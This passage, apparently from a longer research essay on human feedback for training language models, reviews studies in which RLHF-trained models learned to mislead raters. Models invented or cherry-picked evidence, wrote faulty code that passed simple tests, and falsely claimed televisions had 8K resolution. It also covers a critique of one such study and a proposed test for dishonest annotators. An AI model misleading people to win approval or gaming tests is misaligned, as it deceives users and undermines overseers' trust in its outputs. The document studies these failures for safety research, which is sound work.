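*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) presents a method for finding wrong labels without a trusted set. The method was accurate on datasets where the researchers knew which labels were wrong. Removing the labels it identified from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data also improved the trained models. These results are encouraging for cleaning up honest errors, but a method that finds ordinary errors may still miss comparisons that someone has chosen to look normal.

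Records of who supplied each comparison may be more useful than any of these statistics. With them, a team can limit how much any one source contributes, compare sources, and put repeated questions to real people. Deleting the account names from a dataset makes all of this impossible.

### When the model changes the rater's mind

Honest, coherent annotators can still reward a falsehood because they believe it. To detect this, researchers compare annotators' judgments with the truth, or with what the same annotators think later.

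In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five people judged whether the answers were correct, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences.

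| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments before training | Wrong judgments after training | Change in wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | +24.1 points |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Training barely improved correctness, yet people approved more outputs. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people ran. Asking the same people to judge the outputs again would probably have repeated many of their mistakes.

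It isn't clear that ordinary training causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that the stories had been cut so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't tell whether it was correct. When they gave the full stories to both the reward model and a newer language model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking.

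The critics reran only that one setting, without human judges. Reward hacking disappeared even when they cut the stories short again, though the model then learned little, so part of the change came from the newer model and other adjustments. Wen and colleagues' results still show that people under time pressure accept many wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue for those answers, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens when the training setup gives the model a fair chance to be right. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates some incentive to mislead.

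In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared people's immediate satisfaction to the utility they actually got. A chatbot advised shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shoppers and rated the chatbot. A shopper's utility was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if they bought something that didn't meet their requirement, and positive if they bought something suitable, with the highest score for the cheapest suitable option.

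When simulated shoppers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while their utility fell below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, though none of the options did. When the shoppers saw what would happen after the purchase before giving a rating, utility and satisfaction rose together. Liang and colleagues also report better results for real people who used the chatbot trained this way, though the training data came from simulated shoppers.

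Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, replace their own value judgments or take over their personal decisions. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But it was well below average when users had acted on the AI's words or judgments against their own values, partly because they often expressed regret in these conversations.

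These comparisons are observational. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The link from ratings to training is also weaker than it might seem. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard Anthropic preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses to 360 difficult prompts, the model neither clearly favoured nor clearly avoided the harmful ones. Still, the difference between false beliefs and regretted actions suggests a limit to asking people again later. Doing so can reveal a mistake they have since noticed, but someone who still believes a false claim will approve of it again.

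### What attribute-level answers can add

Separate judgments of each attribute give a team more to check than a single verdict that one response is better, which can't be wrong in the way that a claim about 8K resolution can. If an annotator rates a response as accurate and it contains an invented quotation, the team can compare the quotation with the story. This check is most useful when the model has misled a sincere annotator. Asking whether the quotation appears in the story might also prompt the annotator to look.

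An annotator who lies about weights is harder to catch. The annotator who answered with a weight of 0.95 could rate every response's accuracy and brevity truthfully, because the lie was only about how much accuracy matters, and there is no fact to check a weight against. Attribute ratings limit what annotators can misreport, but annotators can still lie about the weights.

Comparing annotators' verdicts with their attribute ratings is more promising when a dishonest annotator has an aim that isn't among the listed attributes. Suppose an annotator secretly favours responses that recommend a certain brand. If they rate the attributes honestly, their verdicts will repeatedly favour the brand more than those ratings predict. To hide this, they would have to rate inaccurate recommendations as accurate, and the team can check some of those ratings. But honest annotators also care about things that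 aren't listed, such as humour, so their verdicts will also differ from what their ratings predict. A team should therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to ask the annotator to explain the choice.

The experiments above don't show how well this would work. Wen and colleagues asked only whether outputs were correct, Liang and colleagues collected overall preferences between conversations, and the poisoning detectors used reward scores. In a direct test, researchers would pay some annotators to promote a hidden aim without getting caught, while others answered honestly. Everyone would give both verdicts and attribute ratings, including some ratings that the researchers could check. The researchers could then count how many dishonest annotators they caught by looking for mismatches, and how many honest annotators with unusual tastes they wrongly flagged.
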